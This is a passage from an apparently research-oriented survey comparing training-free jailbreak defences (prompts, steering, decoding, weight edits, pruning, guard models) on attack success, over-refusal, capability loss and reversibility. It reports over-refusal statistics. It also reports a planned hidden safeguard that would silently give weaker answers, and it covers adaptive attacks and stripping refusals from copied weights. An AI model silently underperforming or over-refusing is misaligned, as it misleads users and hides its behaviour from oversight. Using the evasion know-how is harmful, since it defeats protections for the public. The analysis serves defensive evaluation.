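Each of the five approaches does well in some of its own tests, but those tests used different models, attacks and judges, so nobody can rank the approaches by comparing the results. Si and colleagues came closest to a common test. They ran seven methods and a plain safety prompt on the same benchmarks, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tested methods that add text to the prompt, steer activations or change the choice of words, but not guard models, pruning or weight edits.

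### Eight methods on the same models

The attacks used either gibberish suffixes or fluent prompts evolved by an automatic search, with 200 prompts in each test. Three of the methods use prompting. The goal-priority prompt tells the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness and includes one harmless request with an answer and one harmful request with a refusal. Intention analysis has the model work out what the user wants before it answers, and SAGE has it judge whether the request is safe. Refusal steering adds a fixed vector at one layer, and ROSE contrasts the normal logits with those from an unsafe prompt. DoLa also contrasts logits, but it takes them from different layers and is designed to improve factual accuracy.

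| Mistral 7B | Gibberish suffix | Evolved fluent prompt | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | MT-Bench, out of 10 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78% | 76% | 9% | 8.18 | 55.6% |
| Plain safety prompt | 10% | 61% | 23% | 7.84 | 52.1% |
| Goal-priority prompt | 1% | 0.5% | 38% | 8.93 | 32.8% |
| Intention analysis | 1% | 7% | 36% | 7.36 | 30.1% |
| SAGE | 2% | 100% | 100% | 9.05 | 26.1% |
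| Refusal steering | 39% | 10.5% | 19% | 5.59 | 55.6% |
| DoLa | 77% | 70.5% | 5% | 8.18 | 55.6% |
| ROSE | 18% | 25.5% | 12% | 7.16 | 52.4% |

The goal-priority prompt stopped all but three of the 400 attacks, but it also made the model refuse more than a third of the harmless prompts and lose 23 points on MMLU. Refusal steering worked well against the evolved prompts but much less well against the suffixes, and it seriously degraded the model's conversation. ROSE stopped fewer attacks than the goal-priority prompt but did the least harm of the methods that worked against both kinds of attack.

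Steering did much worse on Llama 3.1 8B. The same refusal steering raised the evolved prompts' success rate from 71% to 77% and cut the suffixes' success rate only from 58% to 49.5%. Si and colleagues used the same layer and strength for all three small models, so this result shows that the settings do not transfer between models, but steering tuned for Llama might still work.

ROSE held up better on Llama 3.1 8B, where the two attacks succeeded 14% and 21.5% of the time. But the model's refusal rate for plain harmful requests fell from 90.5% to 83%, and on the 70-billion-parameter Llama it fell from 88% to 70%. Si and colleagues did not run the jailbreaks on the larger model because preparing them would have taken too long, so their evidence on jailbreaks comes only from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

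### Problems with the measurements

Si and colleagues did not adapt the attacks to the defences, which probably makes the prompt methods look more effective than they are. On Mistral, the plain safety prompt cut the success rate of gibberish suffixes from 78% to 10%, but cut that of the evolved prompts only from 76% to 61%. The pattern was the same on Llama 3.1 8B, where the rates fell from 58% to 5.5% and from 71% to 52.5%. A search fits each suffix closely to one particular input, so adding text may break it regardless of what the text says. Some of the apparent safety could therefore come from disturbing the attack, and an attacker who repeated the search with the safety prompt in place might regain much of the lost success rate.

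The scores for SAGE look like a counting error. According to the table, Mistral with SAGE refused every harmless XSTest prompt and no evolved jailbreak, while its conversation improved. Si and colleagues' phrase matching treats single words such as "harmful" and "illegal" as signs of refusal. A model that first discusses whether a request is harmful will often use those words, even if it then answers fully. The goal-priority prompt also asks for a brief safety check, so phrase matching may have inflated that prompt's results too.

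MMLU seems to be a poor measure of capability loss here. Llama 2 scored no better than guessing before any defence was applied, so its score could hardly fall further. With added prompts, five combinations of model and method scored exactly 22.0%. This would happen if the models gave the same letter every time, so the prompts may have disrupted the answer format without reducing the models' knowledge.

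Steering shows the opposite problem. A vector against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, cut Mistral's MT-Bench score from 8.18 to 1.74 but left its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, at 55.6%. An unchanged MMLU score therefore doesn't show that steering is harmless. MT-Bench scores are probably a better guide to how much capability both kinds of method remove.

### Running time

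Si and colleagues measured how long Llama 2 7B took, on average, to answer an MT-Bench question. Dividing that time by the length of the answer gives a fairer comparison.

| Llama 2 7B | Seconds per answer | Tokens per answer | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8.6 | 324 | 27 |
| Goal-priority prompt | 8.2 | 240 | 34 |
| Refusal steering | 10.8 | 403 | 27 |
| ROSE | 19.3 | 356 | 54 |

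Answers took less time with the goal-priority prompt only because they were a quarter shorter, and some of them may have been refusals. Steering adds almost no time per token. ROSE doubles the time per token because it runs the model twice.

The delay a defence adds also depends on the length of the input. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) timed defences on Llama 3.1 8B with long prompts that each contained 64 examples. The goal-priority method added about 7.5 seconds, a perplexity filter about 0.9, and inserting ten safety examples about 0.3.

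### Combining methods

Si and colleagues also tried eight combinations of a prompt, an activation edit and a decoding method on Llama 2. None improved safety, truthfulness and bias all at once.

The most useful result was a drop in over-refusal. Llama 2 refused 91% of the harmless XSTest prompts with the plain safety prompt alone. Adding ROSE and an edit meant to make answers more truthful reduced this to 37%, slightly below the undefended model's 40%. With this combination, gibberish suffixes succeeded 23.5% of the time, compared with 29% under the prompt alone and 39.5% with no defence. The MT-Bench score was 5.91, about the same as with the prompt alone but a point below the undefended model's. When intention analysis was part of such a combination, its MT-Bench score rose from 4.98 to 6.34, and the suffixes still succeeded only 2% of the time.

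Four combinations used an edit against social bias instead, and their MT-Bench scores fell below 2, which suggests that the model had stopped writing usable text. In one case the success rate of evolved prompts rose from 1% to 71%, though the phrase matching used to score attacks counts incoherent text as a success.

Si and colleagues prefer a combination of the safety prompt, the truthfulness edit and DoLa, which scored 6.20 on MT-Bench. But with this combination, Llama 2 refused 83% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The version with ROSE looks like the better choice for most developers, if they can accept the extra running time.

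### Sixteen defences in an agent

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a newer study by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), covers more of the field. They tested 16 defences in an agent, a model that can use tools and keep a memory, by running nine kinds of jailbreak on 50 harmful goals against Llama 3.1 8B. They had GPT-5-mini judge the answers instead of relying on refusal phrases, and people checked its verdicts. The usefulness score combines the relevance, quality and helpfulness of answers to harmless XSTest prompts.

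| Llama 3.1 8B | Type | Average attack success | Best single attack | Harmless prompts refused | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 34.0% | 76% | 8.0% | 76.0% |
| Prompt Guard | Filter | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Intention analysis | Prompt | 4.2% | 16% | 32.4% | 69.2% |
| Goal-priority prompt | Prompt | 6.2% | 14% | 17.6% | 63.2% |
| Safety reminder | Prompt | 6.4% | 20% | 22.0% | 75.3% |
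| JBShield | Activations | 3.6% | 20% | 87.6% | 32.2% |
| SafeProbing | Decoding | 5.1% | 18% | 6.4% | 74.6% |
| SafeDecoding | Decoding | 17.6% | 44% | 6.4% | 75.2% |

SafeProbing has the best balance of jailbreak resistance, over-refusal and speed. It stopped about as many attacks as the prompt methods did without increasing over-refusal, and it added less than two seconds to a response that took about 14. On Qwen 3.5 4B, though, it nearly doubled the response time, from 72 to 141 seconds.

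Prompt Guard's perfect score is worthless because the filter also blocked every harmless prompt in this set-up. That can't be typical, since Luo and Han found that Prompt Guard 2 reduced usefulness by only 0.8%. An older version or a badly chosen threshold could explain the difference. JBShield, which adjusts jailbreak-related activations, has a milder form of the same problem.

The prompt methods also did well in this test, where the judge did not rely on phrases alone, so the earlier test's results were probably not mainly a counting error.

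SafeDecoding's results on Qwen 3.5 4B, which reasons before it answers, support the concern that the method acts in the wrong place on such models. The model's average reasoning length fell from about 1,020 tokens to 11, and its usefulness fell from 76% to 57%. It also answered slightly more of the plain harmful requests than it did without SafeDecoding.

Mia and colleagues also combined security, usefulness and speed into an overall ranking, and both undefended models finished in the top three. The ranking uses plain harmful requests, of which the undefended Llama answered only 2.5%, so it is of little use for judging resistance to jailbreaks.

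Tests of the agent's intermediate steps are more informative than tests of its final answers. Under an attack aimed at planning, only 11.5% of final answers were harmful, but 91.5% of plans were unsafe. Having the model check its own final answer removed all the harmful answers but left 93.6% of plans unsafe. Measuring attack success on final answers may therefore miss most of the danger from a model that can act through tools.

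### Steering against decoding

Dang and colleagues tested two decoding methods, ROSE and Self-CD, against the same seven attacks as the steering methods. ROSE cut average attack success on Llama 3.1 8B from 61.9% to 20.1%, but on Qwen 2.5 7B only from 58.6% to 55.0%. AdaSteer, which adjusts the steering strength to each input, cut average attack success to about 8% on both models.

That comparison may favour AdaSteer, because the paper that introduced it used the same seven kinds of attack and the same three models. The method's design may therefore suit them unusually well. TERM, Dang and colleagues' own method, did even better, but it had drawbacks that its AlpacaEval scores do not reflect. GSM8K accuracy fell by 2.7 points on Llama and 3.8 on Qwen. On the larger Qwen 3 14B, 15.9% of the attack prompts stopped working under TERM, but another 8.6% began to work.

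Published results conflict on how much ROSE worsens ordinary answers. Dang and colleagues had a judge compare each defended model's answers with the undefended model's, so that 50% means equal quality. ROSE won between 1% and 3% of these comparisons. Si and colleagues found that ROSE left the average score for ordinary instructions on Llama 3.1 8B unchanged, at 7.73 out of 10. Side-by-side comparison is more sensitive to small differences, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large. Self-CD, which also contrasts two sets of logits, won only 1% to 2% of its comparisons, so the low results may come from how Dang and colleagues ran such methods.

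### One attack that appears in three studies

Evolved fluent prompts offer a rough way to compare defences across the three studies. All three studies tested this kind of attack on Llama 3.1 8B, and without a defence it succeeded at similar rates: 71%, 76% and 70%. The success rates of gibberish suffixes varied much more, at 58%, 0% and 40%.

| Success of evolved prompts on Llama 3.1 8B | Si and colleagues | Mia and colleagues | Dang and colleagues |
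|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71% | 76% | 70% |
| Intention analysis | 1% | 0% | – |
| Goal-priority prompt | 3% | 10% | – |
| SafeProbing | – | 12% | – |
| ROSE | 21.5% | – | 17% |
| SafeDecoding | – | 28% | – |
| Refusal steering, fixed strength | 77% | – | – |
| CAST | – | – | 0% |
| AdaSteer | – | – | 0% |
| TERM | – | – | 1% |

Where two studies tested the same defence, their results differ by at most seven points, which is less than chance alone could produce. With 50 goals, for example, a measured rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 22%. We can therefore be fairly confident that the best prompts and the better steering methods stop this attack more often than ROSE or SafeDecoding do.

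A single attack can't settle the ranking, however. CAST stopped every evolved prompt, but requests in cipher always got past it.

### The five approaches side by side

The next table adds guard models, weight edits and pruning, using results from earlier sections. The last column shows whether the attackers adapted their attacks to the defence.

| Method | Models | Attacks | Attack success | Capability | Adaptive test? |
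|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two guard models (Luo and Han) | Vicuna, GPT-3.5 | Five kinds | Down by 86.7% on average | AlpacaEval down by 9.6% | No |
| Anthropic's first practical classifiers | Claude | Automatically generated | 86% → 4.4% | Refusals up by 0.38 points | Yes, later; an automated attack beat them |
| Goal-priority prompt (Mia and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | Nine kinds | 34.0% → 6.2% | Usefulness 76.0% → 63.2% | None described |
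| Fixed refusal steering (Si and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | Suffixes; evolved prompts | 58% → 49.5%; 71% → 77% | MT-Bench 7.50 → 6.81 | No |
| AdaSteer (Dang and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | Seven kinds | 61.9% → 8.1% | AlpacaEval 50% → 50.0% | No |
| TERM (Dang and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | Seven kinds | 61.9% → 3.0% | GSM8K 86.9% → 84.2% | No |
| ROSI weight edit (Abu Shairah and colleagues) | Qwen 2.5 7B | WildJailbreak | 90.7% → 36.7% | MMLU 71.8% → 71.9% | No |
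| General pruning, 20% (Hasan and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B | Ten templates | Refusals up by 8.5% | MMLU 48.3% → 47.5% | No |
| Pruning aimed at unsafe answers | Mistral 7B | Best of four kinds | 54.0% → 21.8% | Quality 8.07 → 7.13 | No |
| SafeDecoding (Mia and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | Nine kinds | 34.0% → 17.6% | Usefulness 76.0% → 75.2% | None described |
| ROSE (Dang and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | Seven kinds | 61.9% → 20.1% | AlpacaEval 50% → 2.8% | No |

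Only rows from the same study can be compared directly. The goal-priority prompt and SafeDecoding were tested against the same attacks in one study, as were AdaSteer, TERM and ROSE in another. The other rows show only how much each method improved on its own baseline. Baselines differ between studies even for the same model. Without a defence, the average attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 34.0% in one study and 61.9% in another.

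Earlier head-to-head tests fill some of the gaps. Luo and Han found that guard models beat prompt rewriting. Assogba and colleagues found that an input filter beat both steering and a safety reminder, but they did not count the filter's false alarms. On Mistral 7B, a long safety prompt resisted jailbreaks better than targeted pruning but caused more over-refusal. In a test of lying rather than jailbreaks, a weight edit did slightly better than steering and a prompt.

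Good guard models and adjustable steering have the strongest results against fixed attacks, and general pruning has the weakest. Prompts do almost as well as the best methods but tend to make the model refuse too much. ROSI is hard to rank because it lowers benchmark scores only slightly but fails to stop many of the harder jailbreaks.

Tests on a related problem suggest that filters might no longer rank first if comparisons included their false alarms. *CounterSteer* (2026) compared defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. On the large model GLM-4.5-Air, a filter let none of 180 attacks through but reduced the system's usefulness on harmless tasks by 42%. Steering caused no measurable loss on those tasks, and under attack the steered system was more than four times as useful as the filtered one. A prompt-based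 defence reduced usefulness by 27% on Llama 3.1 8B.

### What fixed attacks leave out

Most of these results come from attackers who did not know about the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences, some of which retrain the model. They defeated all 12, most with success rates above 90%, whereas the papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported rates near zero. The 12 included filters and prompts but no steering, pruning, weight-editing or decoding methods. The new rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues largely kept the original test for each defence, and those tests differ.

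Tests against fixed attacks can still show that a defence is weak, but not that it is strong. An attacker who knows the defence can also use the fixed attacks, so they will succeed at least as often as the best of those attacks. If SafeDecoding lets one fixed attack through 44% of the time, then 44% is the minimum success rate for an informed attacker. The minimum for AdaSteer on Llama 3.1 8B is much lower, at 18%, but the true rate could be anywhere above that.

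Defenders can reply that most people who misuse a chatbot are non-experts who copy a prompt from the internet and give up if it fails. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that filters are useful against "unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks", but they do not estimate what share of misuse falls into that category.

How much the reply matters depends on the harm that experts can do. Suppose that a service faces 1,000 attempts at misuse, of which 980 use copied prompts and 20 come from experts. One defence stops 95% of the copied prompts and none of the experts, and another stops 80% of the copied prompts and 75% of the experts. The first lets through $49 + 20 = 69$ attempts and the second $196 + 5 = 201$, so the first looks much better. But if each expert success does $w$ times as much harm as a copied one, the second defence is better whenever

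$$49 + 20w > 196 + 5w ,$$

which means whenever $w$ is greater than 9.8. For insults or petty fraud, the first defence is probably the right choice. For help with biological weapons, $w$ could be far above 10.

Once an expert publishes a working jailbreak, people without that expertise can copy it, so a defence that scores well against last year's prompts will not stay effective unless the developer keeps updating it.

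Expert attackers have an easier job when the model and the defence method are public. If a company applies ROSI or AdaSteer to an open-weight model, an attacker may be able to build much the same defended model at home and search for jailbreaks there without risking a ban. Automated attacks can run on an edited or pruned model like any other. With a private guard model, the attacker has to experiment on the live service, where hundreds of thousands of blocked requests would be conspicuous. This may be the best reason to expect a guard model to hold up better in practice, although researchers have not checked this with a common test.

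### A test that could settle the ranking

A fair test would start with one ordinary open-weight model and one that reasons before answering, and would apply all five approaches to both. It would then need to do the following:

1. Tune every defence on the same separate data until each adds the same amount of over-refusal, say two percentage points. Otherwise a defence can win simply by refusing more.
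2. Run three kinds of attack against each defended model: copied prompts, an automatic search that has full details of the defence, and people working for a prize. The people are essential. On the cases where Nasr and colleagues tried both, their automatic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers between them succeeded every time.
3. Give every attacker the same budget and report the share of goals lost after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts.
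4. Have people label a sample of answers from every defended model, because a defence can change the judge's errors. Another survey with the same short title, *SoK* (2026), proposes reporting the gap between the success rates that human and automatic judges find.
5. Measure capability with written mathematics and ordinary instructions as well as multiple-choice questions, and record the time per token.

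Few studies come near this standard. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and 20 of them evaluated attacks by success rate alone.

The test would also have to be larger than most. To have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 10% from one of 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 690 goals for each defence, or somewhat fewer if every defence were tested on the same goals. With five defences and 1,000 attempts per goal, the automatic search alone would need about 3.5 million queries per model. The UK AI Security Institute paid roughly a twentieth of a cent per query in its attack on Anthropic's classifiers. At that price, the queries would cost less than $2,000. Full answers would cost more. Human attackers would cost much more still, since Anthropic's first red-teaming exercise took an estimated 4,720 hours for a single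 defence.

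## Which methods can be undone and which can be inspected

A developer may later have to remove a defence, perhaps because it refuses too many harmless requests, and may also have to explain what it did while it was on. The five approaches differ sharply on both points.

"Reversible" can mean either that the operator can withdraw a defence and get the original model back, or that someone else can remove it. Operators want the first property without the second.

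### Withdrawing a defence

Filters, steering and decoding rules do not change the stored weights, so an operator can switch them off immediately, and new conversations will use the original model. Steering may still affect a conversation already under way, because serving software usually stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, and these were computed with the steering vector applied. To remove the effect, the software has to discard those results and process the conversation again.

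An operator can also withdraw these defences for some customers and keep them for others. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two models have the same weights. The public gets Fable 5, which runs behind extra classifiers, while vetted partners get Mythos 5 without some of them. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes a third arrangement for biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on. If these safeguards were in the weights, Anthropic would need a separate version of the model for each group.

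A defence that is easy to switch off can also be off by mistake. Some contractor traffic bypassed Anthropic's bioweapon filters for 11 months. A weight edit can't lapse like this as long as the company serves the edited file.

### Undoing a change to the weights

Whether an operator can undo a weight edit depends on the kind of edit. Suppose that the operator multiplied a weight matrix $W$ by $I + \alpha rr^{\top}$ to strengthen the refusal direction $r$, which has length one. To find the inverse, try a matrix of the same form:

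$$(I - \beta rr^{\top})(I + \alpha rr^{\top}) = I + (\alpha - \beta - \alpha\beta)\, rr^{\top} .$$

The bracket is zero when $\beta = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so the original matrix is

$$W = \left(I - \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\, rr^{\top}\right) W' .$$

With $r = (0, 1)$ and $\alpha = 1$, the edit turns an output of $(3, 1)$ into $(3, 2)$. The inverse halves the second number, which restores $(3, 1)$.

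ROSI, which adds $\alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^{\top}$ to each matrix, looks harder to undo because $\bar{w}$ is the average row of the original matrix. But the average row of the edited matrix, $\bar{w}'$, is just $\bar{w}$ multiplied by $1 + \alpha\bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average entry of $\hat{s}$. The operator can therefore compute

$$W = W' - \frac{\alpha}{1 + \alpha\bar{s}}\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}'^{\top} ,$$

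unless $1 + \alpha\bar{s}$ happens to be zero.

Both formulas require a record of the edit's direction and strength. The reversal is still only approximate, because models usually store weights as 16-bit numbers, and some common formats keep only two or three significant digits. Rounding after the edit and again after the reversal leaves small errors.

A projection such as ProFS has no inverse. Outputs that differed only along the removed direction become identical, and knowing the direction doesn't recover the difference. The first formula is undefined in this case, because a projection corresponds to $\alpha = -1$, which makes the denominator zero.

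Pruned weights also can't be recovered from the pruned file, because a zero could have replaced any value, such as 0.3 or −0.02. But an operator could save the weights separately before pruning them. Pruning 3% of a model with 7 billion weights removes 210 million. At two bytes for each value and four for its position, the backup would take about 1.3 gigabytes, compared with 14 for the whole model.

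Keeping the original checkpoint, the weights saved before the change, is simpler and restores the exact model after a scaling edit, a projection or pruning. Developers who started from an open-weight model can often download it again if they noted the version. But if someone fine-tuned the model after the edit, the original checkpoint lacks that fine-tuning. This matters for ROSI, which protected Llama 2 better when the edit came before fine-tuning. To remove that edit exactly, a company would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the original model.

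### Stripping a defence off

Run-time defences are part of the serving software. Anyone who copies the weights and runs them elsewhere gets the model without its filters, steering vectors or decoding rules, though its ordinary safety training remains. Anthropic judges that a highly sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. A private model's filters therefore depend partly on keeping its weights secure.

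Weight edits and pruning remain in place when someone copies the model file. However, people who have the weights can remove refusals that a developer has written into them, and they may not need to, because the unedited model is often public. On an open-weight model, then, all five approaches protect the developer's own service, but none reliably controls what people do with copies.

| Method | Can the operator withdraw it? | Does it stay with copied weights? |
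|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | At once | No |
| Activation steering | At once, after clearing stored results | No |
| Scaling edit or ROSI | Nearly, from records; exactly, from the original checkpoint | Yes |
| Projection | Only from the original checkpoint | Yes |
| Pruning | Only from the original checkpoint or the saved weights | Yes |
| Decoding intervention | At once | No |

### Three audiences for transparency

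Si and colleagues argue that training-free methods are easy to roll back. They also argue that these methods are auditable, because versions and logs of each intervention help with tracing problems and complying with regulations, but they don't test this second claim.

A version log can show an auditor what the company changed and when. It doesn't show an operator handling a complaint why the system refused a particular request, or show a user whether a safeguard affected the answer.

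| Method | Operator: why did it refuse? | Auditor: what changed, and when? | User: did a safeguard act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | Clear for a written rule; a guard model gives only a score or category | Good for rules; a guard model needs testing | Yes, if the operator shows a notice |
| Activation steering | Poor, though a log can show whether a condition fired | Good for the settings, poor for their effects | Only if the operator reports it |
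| Refusal-direction editing | Poor | Good, with records and the original file | Only a general notice is possible |
| Pruning | No reason available | Good, with records and the original file | Only a general notice is possible |
| Decoding intervention | Fair: a log can show which words it promoted | Good for the settings | Only if the operator reports it |

Auditors are the best served of the three. If they have both the original and the edited weights, they can check an edit without trusting the company's description. For a scaling edit the difference between the files is

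$$W' - W = \alpha\, r\,(r^{\top}W) .$$

The difference between the original and edited matrices has columns that are all multiples of $r$, so anyone with both files can recover the direction. Comparing the files before and after pruning likewise gives the exact list of removed weights. Without the original, the zeros in a pruned file are still visible, but an edited matrix looks much like any other. In either case, the dates of the changes have to come from the company's records.

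### Why a log entry may not explain a refusal

An operator can resend a refused request with the defence off. If the model then answers repeatedly, the defence probably caused the refusal. This test works for all five approaches, although for edited or pruned models it requires the original weights. It doesn't show which part of the request triggered the defence.

Operators can inspect decoding methods in the most detail. SafeDecoding can log how much it raised the probability of "Sorry" as the first word. SafeProbing can log where in the answer a warning about illegality became likely, which often helps the operator find the harmful passage.

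Steering is harder to interpret, even when the steered feature has a name. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. O'Brien and colleagues, citing Durmus and colleagues, warn that such a label may not predict the effect of steering the feature. Anyone could reproduce the Phi-3 Mini experiment from a log entry such as "feature 22373 set to 12". But nobody could have predicted from that entry, or from the label "refusal", that the model would get most of its GSM8K problems wrong.

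Guard models are neural networks too, so a filter separate from the model isn't necessarily easier to understand. When a classifier blocks an API request to Fable 5, the developer gets a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. The example explanation in Anthropic's documentation says only that the request could enable cyber harm, which adds little to the category. The classifiers also check files, search results and the model's memory, so text the user never typed may have caused the block.

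The category still lets a developer distinguish a classifier's block from a refusal by the model itself, as the developer guide *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains. After steering, a weight edit or pruning, every refusal comes from the model and looks the same.

Auditors can also test a guard that they can't interpret. Anthropic reports that researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June update and found both versions extraordinarily strong. Auditors can learn from such tests how often a guard fails, but not why it blocked a particular customer.

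Pruning gives an operator the least information. The missing weights affect every request, and no component activates when a request is harmful. The operator can see that the pruned model refuses a request the original doesn't, but can't tell why from the list of removed weights.

Reconstructing a refusal also requires the request, and storing requests reduces users' privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases. An auditor who arrives three months later may still find the settings, but the conversations will probably have been deleted.

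### What Fable 5 users were told

Fable 5 shows how the choice of method affects what users can find out. When it launched on 9 June 2026, its classifiers sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Opus 4.8. They did the same with suspected distillation, which is training another model on Fable's answers. Anthropic promised to tell users every time this happened, and expected it in fewer than 5% of sessions.

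Anthropic treated a fourth kind of request differently. The system card described a safeguard against using Fable to develop other frontier language models, for example by building the infrastructure to train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the original wording that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Instead of refusing, Fable would give less effective answers, which Anthropic planned to achieve with methods such as modified prompts, steering vectors or light fine-tuning. The first two are training-free methods of the kind compared here. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

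*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected within hours. Critics felt that a tool should either do what a user asks or openly refuse. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden restriction appalling. Other objections would also have applied to a disclosed restriction. For example, Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

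Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, and flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice. The system card's changelog dates the revision to 11 June and lists the sections that changed. But the revised section on safeguards no longer mentions hidden steering or modified prompts, and a later section refers only to "runtime modification" of the model's capabilities. An auditor would need both versions of the card to learn what the original safeguard was.

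According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a notice currently appears when the model changes, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. Users can't turn off the classifiers, but they can turn off the automatic switch, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation.

People who use Fable 5 through another company's app may learn less about which model answered them. If the app has automatic fallback on and a classifier blocks a request before Fable 5 writes its first word, the answer begins with Opus 4.8's text. Bricken and colleagues note that the stream contains no signal of the change. Later turns in the conversation may go straight to Opus 4.8, also without a marker. The usage record at the end of each response identifies the model that answered, but users depend on the app's developer to pass this on. A company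 that logs only the model it requested will also record the wrong model for these responses.

### The case for keeping a safeguard hidden

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's reason for secrecy. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. A hidden safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, so the company can release the model sooner with very few false alarms.

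The argument has some merit, because every visible block gives an attacker information, and the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on commercial classifiers succeeded by making hundreds of thousands of attempts. Openness also seems to have the predicted drawback, since Anthropic warned of more false alarms when it made the safeguard visible.

However, secrecy also hides a safeguard's mistakes. A researcher flagged by mistake would see a poor answer and probably blame the model or the prompt. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to make its classifiers more precise. It would get few such reports about a safeguard that users could not see, and outsiders would have no good way to check whether false alarms were rare.

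Hidden safeguards can also distort measurements of the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic could report that Fable 5 had fallen back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials, which likely caused the gap. If the safeguard had silently weakened Fable 5's answers instead, an outside tester would have seen only the lower score.

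Determined attackers may be harder to deceive than ordinary users, because they can test the model on problems with known answers and compare it with other models. Weakening a model can also leave visible signs. Anthropic says early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures.

A company can disclose that a safeguard acted without revealing the safeguard's thresholds or weights. It can also make probing more expensive by charging for blocked requests. Anthropic did not at first charge for requests that a classifier blocked before any output, but now does for biology, distillation and frontier model development, to disrupt coordinated attacks. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 660,000 blocked prompts of 500 tokens each would cost $3,300, whereas the UK institute's attacks cost a few hundred dollars. People whose harmless requests the classifier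 blocks also pay, though Anthropic charges only in the categories where it finds the fewest false alarms.

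## When a developer who cannot retrain should use them

A developer can use training-free measures as a lasting layer of defence or as a stopgap until the next training run, but these measures can also give false reassurance.

The argument for keeping a training-free layer permanently is that retraining never makes a model fully secure. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, point out that attackers have publicly broken even leading trained defences within hours of release. Anthropic can retrain its models and still runs classifiers around them. A filter can also apply different rules to different customers, such as the stricter refusals that Si and colleagues suggest for regulated industries.

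People who prefer a stopgap can argue that every extra measure takes time and blocks some harmless requests, so a developer should remove it once the model itself refuses harmful requests. Si and colleagues add that developers can use the refusals a temporary measure produces as examples in the next round of fine-tuning.

Sceptics can point out that Nasr and colleagues defeated 12 published defences. They can also cite *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which found that guards such as Llama Guard stopped as few as 12% of jailbreaks of a kind missing from their training data. A company that trusted a guard's usual scores might release a product it would otherwise have held back.

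Whether a training-free defence offers lasting protection depends mostly on whether the developer controls the traffic and keeps updating the defence. A filter on a hosted service can remain a layer of protection if the developer maintains it, but after a year without updates it is closer to false reassurance.

### What "cannot retrain" means

Developers who say they cannot retrain may face any of four obstacles, which leave different options open.

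| Obstacle | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|
| No access to the weights | Filter prompts, add instructions, check answers, and sometimes pay the provider to fine-tune |
| No hardware or data for training | Use any of the five approaches, and often fine-tune lightly on rented hardware |
| No time | Add a rule or an example to a filter now and train later |
| A version fixed by contract or certification | Put filters around the model, if the agreement covers only the model |

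If a developer cannot retrain because the changed model would need fresh approval, steering, weight edits, pruning and decoding changes may need it too, because they all alter the approved model's answers. A filter leaves the answers to accepted requests unchanged, but adding one may still need approval if the certificate covers the whole product.

A lack of hardware is often a matter of degree. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters against a single jailbreak. They went once through 1,000 examples for two of the models and 5,000 for the other two, using two Nvidia H100 graphics processors. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, that comes to

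$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (5 \times 10^{5}) = 2.4 \times 10^{16}$$

operations, about a minute's work for one H100 at 40% of its peak speed.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. Ordinary fine-tuning needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, so this model would take about 128 gigabytes to train but only 16 to run. Training a small add-on while leaving the original weights unchanged takes much less memory. For many hosts, the hardest part is then checking how the fine-tuning affected the model's other behaviour.

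### Fine-tuning and steering against the same jailbreak

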